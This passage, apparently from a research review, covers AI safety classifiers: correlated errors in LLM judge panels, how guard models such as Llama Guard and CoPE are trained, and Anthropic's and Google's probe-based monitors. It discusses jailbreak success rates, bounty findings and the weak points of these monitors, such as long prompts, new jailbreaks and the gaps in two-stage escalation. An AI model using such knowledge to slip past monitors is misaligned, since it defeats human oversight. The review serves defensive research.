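Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With ten judges and a correlation of 0.21, the panel was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. On a set of answers compared for safety, it was equivalent to 2.9. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that another panel, with nine judges, was equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on the same 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

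Choosing judges from different developers didn't prevent them from making many of the same errors. In Hossain and colleagues' safety comparison, the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.60, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Combining leading models with small open ones made the errors less correlated and produced the most accurate majority vote in that comparison.

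Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the reference labels. The three leading models matched the safety labels only 71% of the time. When a label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly appears to make the same mistake. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the labels hardly affected the correlation for their open models, but this is a weak test because real labelling errors tend to occur on particular kinds of answer.

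They also tested whether preference training makes judges err together. After they fine-tuned three small models with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the average error correlation fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. This is evidence against preference training in general as the cause, but the experiment did not teach the models to refuse. Karne didn't compare models before and after refusal training either, so it is still unknown whether that training adds to the weakness.

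## Llama Guard and CoPE: separate models trained to label

A guard starts as a general language model and learns from examples how to label content. Its developer can start from a base model, which has had no refusal training, or from a chat model, which usually has. If refusal training made models worse at judging harm, developers would have a reason to prefer base models. Many well-known guards do start from base models, but their developers give other reasons.

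### How Meta built Llama Guard

Inan and colleagues built the first Llama Guard in 2023 from the base model Llama 2 7B. They chose the smallest of the three Llama 2 sizes mainly because it is cheaper to run.

Llama Guard's training prompts were users' opening messages from conversations that Anthropic had collected for research on harmlessness. An internal Llama model wrote the replies, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's red team, which normally tries to provoke harmful output from models, then labelled every prompt and reply as safe or unsafe and gave each a category. This produced 13,997 prompts with replies, three quarters of which were used for training. About half of the prompts were safe. Of the harmful ones, 3,915 were about planning crimes and only 89 were about suicide or self-harm.

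Each input to Llama Guard has four parts:

- the task, which is to check either the user's messages or the chatbot's replies
- the policy, a numbered list of harm categories that describes what each one allows and forbids
- the conversation
- the required output format

Llama Guard's original policy had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, criminal planning, illegal weapons, controlled substances, and self-harm. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and if "unsafe", it lists the codes of the violated categories on a new line. In one example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The reply violates the criminal planning category, although the question is safe.

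Llama Guard's score is the probability that its first output token is "unsafe". Every training example ends in one of two labels, "safe" or "unsafe", so the training data contains no examples of declining to judge. Without this training, Llama 2 7B produced only malformed output when the researchers gave it the same kind of task.

Inan and colleagues also altered some examples to make the guard depend on the list of categories. In some, they removed categories that the text didn't violate. In others, they removed every category that the text did violate and changed the label to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers so that the guard couldn't memorise them.

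They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises a classifier's precision at every level of recall. A perfect score is 1.

| Test set | Llama Guard | OpenAI's moderation service | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's own prompts | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Meta's own replies | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI's moderation dataset | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
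| ToxicChat | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

Llama Guard had a large lead on Meta's data partly because only it had learned Meta's categories. OpenAI's service had the same advantage on OpenAI's dataset, yet Llama Guard nearly matched it when given OpenAI's categories in the prompt, and scored 0.872 when the prompt also included a few examples per category. None of the three had trained on ToxicChat, and Llama Guard's lead there was small.

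Llama Guard's developers warn that it may write unsafe text if used as a chatbot, because it has had no safety training for chat. A model can evidently learn to recognise harmful requests without learning to refuse them.

### What Llama Guard 4 changed

The current version, Llama Guard 4, has 12 billion parameters, accepts images as well as text, and covers 14 categories. Thirteen come from a standard list by the industry group MLCommons, and the other is abuse of code-running tools. According to Meta's model card, *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, the guard began as the pretrained version of Llama 4 Scout. Some layers of Scout contain sixteen specialised components, called experts, and a router that selects among them for each token. Meta removed these experts and the routers, kept the one expert that processes every token, and trained the smaller model on data from earlier guards plus new multilingual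 and multi-image examples.

Llama Guard 4 is therefore related to the chat version of Scout but wasn't trained directly from it. The chat version did better than Llama Guard 4 in the Bluesky test by Majumdar and colleagues. However, the two models differ in size as well as in training, so the result doesn't show that guard training made Scout worse.

In Meta's internal test, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of harmful English replies and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones. Its recall was 4 percentage points higher than Llama Guard 3's, and its false alarm rate was 3 points lower. In seven other languages, it caught 43% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 3% of harmless ones.

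Tests by the developers of a rival guard favour the older version. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen team, compares guards by F1, a score that is high only if precision and recall are both high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On seven public sets of English prompts, Llama Guard 4 had an average F1 of 75.9%, compared with 79.4% for Llama Guard 3. On replies, the averages were 67.5% and 70.7%. These results disagree with Meta's internal test, possibly because that test follows the policy the guard was trained on, while the public sets use several others.

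### Base models and chat models as starting points

Guards differ in where they start:

| Guard | Starting model | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Llama 2 7B | Base |
| Llama Guard 3 | Llama 3.1 8B | Base |
| Llama Guard 4 | Llama 4 Scout, reduced | Base |
| WildGuard | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Base |
| CoPE | Gemma 2 9B | Base |
| Qwen3Guard | Qwen3 | Chat |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | gpt-oss | Chat |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Chat |
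| ShieldGemma | Gemma 2 | Unclear |
| Granite Guardian | Granite 3 | Unclear |

The entry for Llama Guard 3 comes from Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*. The entry for the guard model from Roblox, a gaming platform, comes from *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025). Roblox trained its guard on more than 384,000 policy instructions with varying lists of categories.

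It is harder to tell whether ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian were trained from base or chat models. In *ShieldGemma* (2024), Google describes its guards as built on Gemma 2, and in *CoPE* (2025), Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues list IBM's Granite models as the starting point for Granite Guardian. Gemma 2 and Granite both include base and chat versions. The term "base model" doesn't always help, because developers also use it for whatever model they start from, even a finished guard.

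None of the reasons developers give for choosing which model to train concerns refusal training. Inan and colleagues wanted low costs, and Chakrabarti and colleagues wanted a model small enough to run quickly on modest hardware. Rao and colleagues chose Mistral for WildGuard because it scored slightly higher than the other candidates. Meta wanted to reuse Scout's pretraining.

Starting from a chat model has practical advantages. The Qwen team treats moderation as an instruction-following task, which a chat model can already do. The guards in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) reason through a policy that the user supplies, and the gpt-oss models they come from already reason before answering. Granite Guardian needs less flexibility in its output because it answers "Yes" or "No" to a question about one risk, and a platform can set a threshold on the probability. *Granite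 Guardian* (2024) advises users who write their own risk definitions to test them first.

TechInformed reported that OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models were more accurate than the gpt-oss models they were trained from on an internal OpenAI test with several policies. OpenAI acknowledged that large classifiers trained on labelled examples can do better on some complex risks. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, OpenAI trained the internal tool on which the guards are based by giving it policy-labelling tasks and rewarding consistent judgments. The comparison with gpt-oss shows that extra training can make a chat model a better moderator, but it doesn't show whether the earlier refusal training had held the model back.

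Whether a guard was trained from a base model or a chat model also doesn't predict how well it does. In Karne's test on requests that the protected model answered, gpt-oss-safeguard caught the most and Llama Guard 3 the fewest, but WildGuard, trained from a base model, caught more than Qwen3Guard, trained from a chat model.

### The same training data from different starts

A better comparison holds the training data constant. In an appendix, Rao and colleagues report results from training six starting models on WildGuard's data. The table gives F1 scores on public test sets and their own test set.

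| Starting model | Prompts, public | Replies, public | Prompts, own | Replies, own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 86.1% | 82.4% | 88.9% | 75.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 86.0% | 78.8% | 88.2% | 75.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 86.0% | 79.1% | 89.5% | 75.1% |
| Tulu 2 SFT 7B | 87.0% | 81.0% | 89.1% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 86.0% | 81.8% | 88.6% | 77.3% |
| OLMo 1.7 7B | 85.9% | 79.7% | 88.4% | 76.2% |

The most useful comparison is between guards built from Llama 2 7B and from Tulu 2, which is Llama 2 7B with instruction training. Starting from Tulu 2 raised three of the four scores by 1.0 to 3.6 points and lowered the other by 0.4. Instruction training evidently did little harm and may have helped the guard judge replies, although the table has only one score per test and no margins of error.

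This pair doesn't isolate the effect of refusal training. In a separate test by Rao and colleagues, another version of Tulu 2 complied with 79.8% of the harmful jailbreak prompts, so the family probably had little refusal training. Apparently no one has published an experiment that trains the same guard from two copies of a model, one with refusal training and one without.

The training data had a much larger effect than the starting model. Llama Guard was also trained from Llama 2 7B, and its F1 on the public sets was 74.4% for prompts and 62.4% for replies. The same starting model trained on WildGuard's data scored 86.0% and 79.1%. WildGuard's data had about eight times as many examples and included jailbreaks. When Rao and colleagues left the synthetic jailbreaks and the harmless prompts written in the same style out of the training data, WildGuard's F1 on these kinds of prompts fell from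 85.5% to 77.1%.

A developer can also start from a model already trained as a guard. Inan and colleagues found that Llama Guard trained on 20% of ToxicChat's training examples did about as well as Llama 2 7B trained on all of them. But *CompanionSafe* (2026), a study of conversations with AI companions, found no consistent benefit. After the same training, Llama Guard 3 reached 73.5% accuracy, the chat model Qwen3 8B 68.3%, and Qwen3Guard 67.0%. Earlier training as a guard may have helped Llama, but Qwen3Guard did slightly worse than the chat model. Each accuracy figure comes from a single training run.

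### How chat models affect the training data

Refusal training makes it harder for developers to generate examples of harmful replies. The Qwen team found that safety-trained models rarely wrote any, so it used base models such as Qwen2.5 72B instead. Rao and colleagues told several models to comply with harmful prompts and included three uncensored Dolphin models.

Chat models also supply many of the training labels. Several Qwen models voted on the labels for Qwen3Guard's data, and GPT-4 labelled much of WildGuard's. In an audit of 500 items, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators on 92% of the prompts but only 82% of the replies. A guard that starts from a base model can still learn a chat model's standard of harm from these labels, including any tendency to over-flag. The first Llama Guard avoided this by using human labels.

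The proportion of safe to unsafe training examples also affects how strict a guard is. The Qwen team found that doubling the share of safe examples made a guard pass more borderline text, so a guard can become too strict or too lenient without any refusal training. The team used this effect to train stricter and looser versions, then marked the items on which the versions disagreed as "controversial". Qwen3Guard learned this as a third label, which a platform can treat as either safe or unsafe.

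*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* reports a headline average F1 of 90.0% on English prompts for its 8-billion-parameter guard, but this figure uses whichever setting works better on each test set. With either setting used throughout, the average is about 86%, close to WildGuard's 85.8% and slightly below the 87.0% of another guard, PolyGuard. A platform can choose the setting that suits its policy, but in this comparison only Qwen3Guard's score benefited from switching between settings.

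The team also wrote pairs of similar prompts, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", to train the guard not to treat harmless words like "how to make" as a sign of harm. Xue and colleagues found that refusal training can create this kind of false association in a chat model.

### Training CoPE on contradictory policies

Llama Guard's altered examples show that the right label depends on the policy. Chakrabarti and colleagues made this the main principle of CoPE, a guard from the company Zentropi. They left Gemma 2 9B's weights unchanged and trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights. CoPE takes a policy and a text, and outputs 1 if the policy applies to the text and 0 if it doesn't.

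Each training example consists of a policy, a text and a label. The same text appears with different policies, often with different labels. One hate speech policy might forbid even subtle slights against many groups, while another forbids only violent threats against a few. A post that repeats a stereotype without threatening anyone would violate the first policy but not the second.

A simple calculation shows why this forces the model to use the policy. Let p be the share of the training policies that a text violates. A model that ignores the policy has to give the text the same label every time, so its accuracy on that text is at most:

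best accuracy without reading the policy = max(p, 1 − p)

If a post violates three of five policies, a model that reads only the post can label it correctly under at most 60% of them. If the post violates all five, the limit is 100%, and the model can learn the label without reading the policy. The method therefore depends on having many posts on which the policies disagree.

CoPE also depends on clear policies. If a policy forbids "offensive content", a model can rely on general ideas of offensiveness. Chakrabarti and colleagues instead wrote policies with definitions, exceptions and borderline examples, and avoided rules that require judging whether a claim is true or what its writer intended.

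To find ambiguities, they had Claude 3 Opus reword each policy without changing its meaning. SafetyKit, a moderation tool that runs on GPT-4, then labelled the same texts under both wordings. If the labels differed, the wording was probably unclear, so people reviewed those texts and revised the policy. They repeated this until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9. This saved a lot of human labelling, but reviewers would not have seen a mistake that SafetyKit made under both wordings.

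For each subject, the team wrote a moderate policy and four stricter or more lenient ones. For some subjects, it then made three to five small variations of each, for example by removing one group from the list of protected groups. This gave 15 to 25 policies per subject. Two nearly identical policies can require opposite labels, so a model needs more than a rough impression of a policy's strictness to label correctly.

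### CoPE's test results

Chakrabarti and colleagues tested CoPE on texts and policy variations kept out of training. The table gives F1 scores. A dash means they left out a guard because its fixed categories didn't cover the subject.

| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, own data | 91% | 87% | 73% | 74% | 80% |
| Hate speech, Ethos dataset | 84% | 84% | 74% | 83% | 82% |
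| Toxicity, own data | 90% | 75% | 49% | – | – |
| Sexual content, own data | 89% | 82% | 64% | 60% | 85% |
| Self-harm, own data | 88% | 88% | 70% | 73% | 78% |
| Harassment, own data | 73% | 30% | 50% | – | 52% |

On the team's own hate speech data, CoPE caught 93% of the violations, and 89% of its flags were correct. GPT-4o caught only 78% of the violations, but 97% of its flags were correct. Llama 3.1 8B caught 96%, but only 59% of its flags were correct.

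CoPE's developers ran all these tests, and Ethos was the only outside dataset. The same process produced the labels for the other test sets and the training data, so CoPE could learn how SafetyKit and the team's reviewers tended to resolve unclear cases, while GPT-4o had only the policy text. On Ethos, CoPE's lead over GPT-4o disappeared, and its lead over Llama Guard 3 shrank from 17 points to one. Some of CoPE's advantage on the team's data may therefore come from familiarity with this labeling process rather than better reading of the policies.

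CoPE did worst on harassment, where it missed 22% of the violations and 31% of its flags were wrong. Chakrabarti and colleagues don't know whether the subject is inherently difficult or their data are inconsistent. GPT-4o made no wrong flags but caught only 17% of the violations, so it may have applied a much narrower definition of harassment than the labellers did.

GPT-4o missed most of the harassment, which would be unexpected if safety training simply made chat models over-flag. On toxicity, it caught 89% of the violations, but 36% of its flags were wrong. The toxicity policies covered only rudeness towards other people in the conversation, so GPT-4o may have flagged other kinds of rudeness. Llama 3.1 8B had low precision on every subject, between 33% and 62%, consistent with its high false alarm rate in Safety-Flag.

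The scores also don't show how much the contradictory policies contributed. To measure that, the researchers would have had to train another copy of Gemma on the same number of examples with only one policy per subject. An overall F1 can also be high if most texts are easy to label under every policy. A stricter test would use only texts whose correct label changes between two policies and count how often the guard gets both labels right, so a guard that ignored the policy would score zero.

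### Damage from fine-tuning

A company may want to adapt a guard to its own field by training it further. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) report in *When Safety Geometry Collapses* that this can damage a guard even if the new data are harmless. They fine-tuned three guards on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each guard 20 harmful prompts and used keywords to classify its outputs as refusals, harmful answers or ambiguous.

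| Guard | Refusals, before → after | Harmful answers, before → after | Ambiguous, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 85% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 15% → 100% |
| WildGuard | 35% → 5% | 0% → 5% | 65% → 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 5% → 15% | 5% → 10% | 90% → 75% |

With 20 prompts, each counts for 5 percentage points. WildGuard went from seven refusals to one, and Llama Guard 3 from one to three.

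A more serious problem is that a guard is supposed to label requests, not refuse them. The undamaged Llama Guard 3 was presumably working normally, yet it refused one prompt in 20, and 90% of its output counted as ambiguous. The researchers don't report a miss rate or a false alarm rate, so the table shows that fine-tuning changed what the guards wrote, but not how much worse they became at labelling.

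In another test, attacks on WildGuard succeeded 9.2% of the time before fine-tuning and 17.1% after. Llama Guard 3 judged which attacks succeeded. The success rate seems to measure how often WildGuard wrote harmful text, not how often it mislabeled requests.

A numerical fault may have caused Granite Guardian's collapse. After fine-tuning, the measured distance between its average activations for harmful and harmless prompts was exactly zero, and so was the similarity of its activations to the original ones. A fault that set all the activations to zero would explain why every such measure was zero, while losing the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts normally would not.

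WildGuard's output changed much more than the information inside the model. Its activations still separated harmful from harmless prompts about as well as before, measured by the distance between the two groups relative to the spread within them. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a chat model on harmful answers removed its refusals but barely changed its harm signal.

The fragility of refusal training in chat models is better established. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Qi and colleagues in which refusals fell by about 55 percentage points after harmless fine-tuning. *Multitask Mayhem* (2024) found that fine-tuning made chat models easier to attack with three of four kinds of task, though they still blocked harmful requests for ordinary text generation. Even before any fine-tuning, adding Meta's guard to Llama 3.1 8B reduced the success rate of harmful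 requests presented as classification tasks only from 80.4% to 65.5%.

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues argue that guards are more fragile than chat models because guards represent harm mostly in a few directions. The evidence for this is weak, since only Granite Guardian lost more than 55 points, while WildGuard lost 30 and Llama Guard 3 gained 10.

Their proposed remedy adds a penalty during fine-tuning:

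total loss = task loss + λ × (change along the directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts)

The penalty emphasizes the directions in which the guard's activations are strongest, and λ rises when the new task and the penalty pull the model's weights in opposite directions. With this method, Granite Guardian's refusal rate after fine-tuning was 75% instead of zero, and attacks on WildGuard succeeded 3.6% of the time, less often than before any fine-tuning. These results have the same measurement problems as the others.

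Fine-tuning sometimes improves a guard instead of harming it. Llama Guard improved when Inan and colleagues trained it on ToxicChat, and Qwen3Guard improved when Karne added both harmful and harmless requests in several wordings. Both sets of new examples had safety labels. By contrast, Alpaca contains general questions and answers, which train a guard to behave like a chatbot. A company that adapts a guard can reduce the risk of harming it by using labelled examples of harmful and harmless requests in the guard's own format, and by measuring misses and false alarms again afterwards.

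## Constitutional classifiers: from separate filters to reuse of the protected model

Anthropic trains constitutional classifiers to stop people from using its Claude models to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The name refers to the source of their training data, a constitution that lists allowed and forbidden kinds of content. In the first version, from January 2025, the classifiers were separate models that read the text of a conversation. The second version, from January 2026, starts with a probe that reads Claude's own activations. This takes far less compute, but it makes the monitor depend on the model it checks.

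*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which was meant to block universal jailbreaks, strategies that get detailed answers to most of the harmful questions in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, so a person without training would need reliable help with nearly all of them.

### From a constitution to training examples

The constitution for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring, producing or dispersing the most dangerous chemicals. Its much longer list of allowed content includes ordinary chemistry, everyday subjects such as gardening, and even harmful requests unrelated to chemical weapons, such as how to make a fake ID. The classifier should pass the fake ID request and leave it to Claude's refusal training, whereas a general guard such as Llama Guard should flag it.

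Sharma and colleagues used a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to avoid harm, to write prompts for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The model still refused occasionally, so they used another model to find the refusals and removed them. They made more examples by translating the existing ones, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and added harmless text from contractors.

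Adding examples from the allowed list improved jailbreak detection by over 40% compared with using only the general harmless text. The researchers set each classifier's threshold to keep false alarms below a limit. A classifier that has learned to recognise legitimate chemistry can use a lower threshold without exceeding that limit, so it catches more harmful requests.

The input classifier reads the prompt and predicts a verdict in words, much as Llama Guard does. The output classifier instead produces a score after every token of Claude's answer, estimating whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the score crosses a threshold, the answer stops. During training, the prediction at token t is:

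p(t) = (1 − ω) × s(t) + ω × max(s(1), …, s(t))

Here s(t) is the classifier's score at token t, and ω rises from 0 to 1 during training. At first, the classifier learns from its score at every token, which keeps training stable. Later, it learns only from the highest score so far. This matches how the classifier works in practice, where a single high score ends the answer and Claude can't take back what the user has already read. In a test on 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the two classifiers blocked 96.7%, but in 1.2% of the attempts the output classifier stopped the answer only after Claude had revealed something harmful.

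### Which models the classifiers started from

The classifiers in the main automated test started from the pretrained base model of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had no refusal training. Sharma and colleagues chose it after comparing three versions of Haiku: the base model; the chat model, trained to be helpful, honest and harmless; and a version trained further to be helpful even when that meant being harmful. With the same data and settings, the base model produced the best input and output classifiers.

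Their explanation is that chat training teaches a model a concept of harm that conflicts with the constitution's. For example, a chat model may treat any discussion of explosives as harmful, while the constitution covers only explosives used in chemical weapons.

This is evidence that harmlessness training can make a model a worse starting point for a classifier, and it is more direct than any test of the open guards. It doesn't isolate the effect of refusal training, because the chat model also had instruction training that the base model lacked. The version with further helpful-only training also did worse than the base model, although that training should have weakened its refusals. Either some effect of the harmlessness training remained, or chat training of any kind makes a model harder to turn into a classifier.

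A classifier that starts from a chat model can still perform well. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared several classifiers for biological weapons, and the best one had started from a fully trained chat model. It was also the largest model in the comparison, which may explain its lead.

Anthropic built the prototype for the human test from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on the 2026 version, from Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a smaller internal model. Neither paper specifies whether these models had already had refusal training.

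### Tests of the first version

Sharma and colleagues tested two different systems. People attacked the prototype, while an improved version faced only automated tests.

For the human test, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 people actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours by the researchers' estimate. They submitted 113 reports. None showed Claude answering all ten target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, though nine showed more than six answers at that level. But the prototype was too strict for real use because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

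The improved classifiers protected a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that they cut the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, and they increased compute use by 23.7%. The improved system was practical to run, but the 2025 study had human attackers test only the earlier one, which withstood thousands of hours of attack.

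Claude already had harmlessness training, so the 86% suggests this training alone gives little protection against determined attempts. A smaller comparison using prompts from the human test supports this. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a helpful-only model, 14% on a model with harmlessness training, and 0.5% when both classifiers protected the model. The first two rates are probably low because many attackers had changed the meaning of the question to get past the classifiers, so even a helpful-only model didn't give the harmful answer.

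The rise in refusals was small on average across all subjects but much larger for chemistry. In a sample of 1,000 real conversations about chemistry, Claude refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, which nearly doubled the total. On chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science exam, the classifiers' false alarm rate was 26%, compared with 1.5% on an easier exam.

These classifiers started from a base model, so their own refusal training can't have caused the false alarms. Larger classifiers raised fewer false alarms at the same robustness. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the smaller ones mostly lacked the knowledge to judge difficult chemistry.

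Longer testing exposed more weaknesses. Anthropic ran a public demonstration from 3 to 10 February 2025 (The Decoder, 2025), and has since acknowledged that a participant in a bug bounty programme found one universal jailbreak. In later tests of a system with the same design, attackers found four strategies that got it to answer every target question in at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

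### Judging the answer together with its prompt

In the first design, each classifier received only one side of the conversation. This was a weakness because an answer can look harmless to a reader who doesn't know what the user asked. The 2026 version therefore uses an exchange classifier, which first judges the prompt and then, as Claude writes the answer, judges the answer in the context of the prompt. Brown and colleagues had similarly found that models checking their own prompts missed less when they were also given the answer.

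*Constitutional Classifiers++* defines a high-risk jailbreak as one that gets useful answers to more than five of eight target questions. Attackers found 13 of these in 695,000 attempts on the separate input and output classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier, about half the rate. However, the exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run, because a larger model had to read the answers as well.

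To reduce the computing required, the researchers added a smaller classifier that screens every exchange and passes about 10% to the larger one. A false alarm by the smaller classifier uses some extra computing but doesn't cause a refusal, so it can flag far more exchanges than the larger one. The two-stage system used less than a fifth as much computing as the exchange classifier, although updating the larger classifier and its software would have cut computing to a third without the first stage.

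About 77% of the remaining computational overhead came from the first stage, because it still had to process every conversation with a separate model. Reusing Claude's own computation in the first stage could remove most of that overhead.

### A probe as the first stage

Claude computes its activations anyway, so a probe that reads them adds almost no computation. For a model the size of Gemma 3 27B, a probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

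Cunningham and colleagues had already tried this on prompts about biological weapons. Their best probes performed about as well as a separate classifier that adds 2% to the computation. Retraining only the last layer of the large model worked better, slightly beating a separate classifier that adds about 25%. They compared the classifiers only at false alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, which avoids much of the problem that Karne found with ordinary AUROC.

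The probe in the 2026 system also reads Claude's answer, and this makes it harder to train. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful answer may begin with several harmless sentences. A probe trained to call every token of that answer harmful would learn to distrust harmless openings. The researchers dealt with this in two steps. They averaged the probe's scores over the last 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't trigger a flag, and they weighted the errors by those averages:

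loss = Σ w(t) × error(t), where w(t) = e^a(t) / Σ e^a

Here a(t) is the average score at token t, and error(t) measures how far the prediction at that token is from the label. The weight is close to zero where the probe detects no harm, so there is almost no penalty for classifying the harmless opening of a harmful exchange as harmless. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm gets a large weight and a large penalty.

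The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, with every classifier set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary WildChat conversations. Attacks got past the probe about 1.4% of the time. It did better than the smaller separate classifier and almost as well as the one based on Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless science questions.

In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and escalates those above a threshold to a separate classifier, also based on Haiku 4.5. The decision then depends on both scores:

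final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Anthropic ran this system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic and the full system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of escalated exchanges. The table compares the four designs, with compute shown relative to the first.

| Design | Computing cost | High-risk jailbreaks found | Refusals on real traffic |
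|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Reusing the protected model almost certainly saves a lot of compute. Anthropic estimates that the classifiers now add roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first version.

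Refusals fell by about a third in the 2026 comparison, from 0.073% of traffic for a rebuilt version of the original design to 0.05% for the new system. The exchange classifier and the two-stage system without a probe refused even less. Anthropic describes 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but the older figure comes from a different test with a different constitution.

The jailbreak counts are too small to rank the designs. Attackers found one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts on the probe system. They would have found about 1.7 at the rate for the two-stage system without a probe, and about 3.7 at the rate for the original design, so the result is weak evidence that the probe system is the most robust. The conditions also changed between tests. Anthropic raised the top reward, replaced four of the eight questions and gave the later attackers sample questions with marking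 schemes, which probably made their work easier.

In the final test, which took an estimated 1,700 hours, no one found a jailbreak that made the probe system answer all eight questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Testers also found no such jailbreak for the two-stage system without a probe, but experts outside the bounty programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort. The probe system may also be vulnerable to that kind of attack.

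### Probes against cyber misuse

Google was working on the same problem at the same time. According to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), the two companies independently arrived at very similar designs, in which a probe checks all traffic and a language model checks the cases the probe flags. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Its findings informed the probes that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini.

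Very long prompts were the main technical difficulty. A simple probe averages its scores over all tokens, so a harmful sentence among hundreds of thousands of words of code hardly changes the result. This kind of probe, when trained on short prompts, missed 99% of the harmful requests in long ones. The researchers' preferred probe scores windows of ten tokens and uses the highest score. The table compares it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to classify the same requests.

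| Test | Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | Preferred probe |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary coding prompts | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| False alarms, legitimate security questions | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Misses, short harmful requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses, harmful requests in long prompts | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| Misses, conversations that turn harmful | 13.5% | 26.3% |
| Misses, known jailbreaks | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| Misses, newly generated jailbreaks | 20.7% | 42.5% |

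The probe needed less than a ten-thousandth as much computing to run. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* reports that probes on another model, Llama 3.3 70B, needed about a millionth of the computing that comparable language model monitors did.

The probe did better on known jailbreaks but missed twice as many of the newly generated ones, so a good result on old attacks may not hold for new ones. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence. Their probes also read only the user's side of the conversation, so they can't use signs of harm that appear once the model starts to answer.

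The probe classified the clear cases at both ends of its scale, and Gemini 2.5 Flash handled the uncertain ones. Together they made fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was extending its probes of Claude's internal activity to cybersecurity, to flag possible misuse in real time, and that the company expected them to cause friction for legitimate security researchers. Such friction seems likely given Google's results, in which even the better of the two methods in the table flagged about one in 15 legitimate security questions, because defenders and attackers often ask about the same things.

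### Shared computation and shared errors

The first design was only partly separate from Claude. Its classifiers belonged to the same Claude 3.5 family as the model they protected, and the prototype's classifiers came from that model itself, but they processed the text independently. The newer probe relies on the representation Claude has formed, so a prompt that leads Claude to represent a harmful request as harmless may mislead the probe too.

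In the two-stage design, the second classifier can't catch harmful exchanges that the probe misses, because it receives only what the probe escalates. Suppose Claude answers 100 harmful requests, the probe escalates 80 of those exchanges, and the second classifier catches 90% of the ones it receives. The system then catches 72. With the same 90% recall, the second classifier would catch 90 if it read all 100.

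Karne's results show that this could be a serious problem, because probes on Gemma missed nearly four in five of the indirectly worded requests that Gemma answered. Anthropic's probe has several advantages over the Gemma probes. It covers a narrow subject, and its training data includes many disguised requests. It also keeps running while Claude answers, and Chua and colleagues found that a weakened harm signal can return at that stage. Finally, it can flag much more, since it escalates 5.5% of traffic, while Karne allowed a false alarm rate of only 1%.

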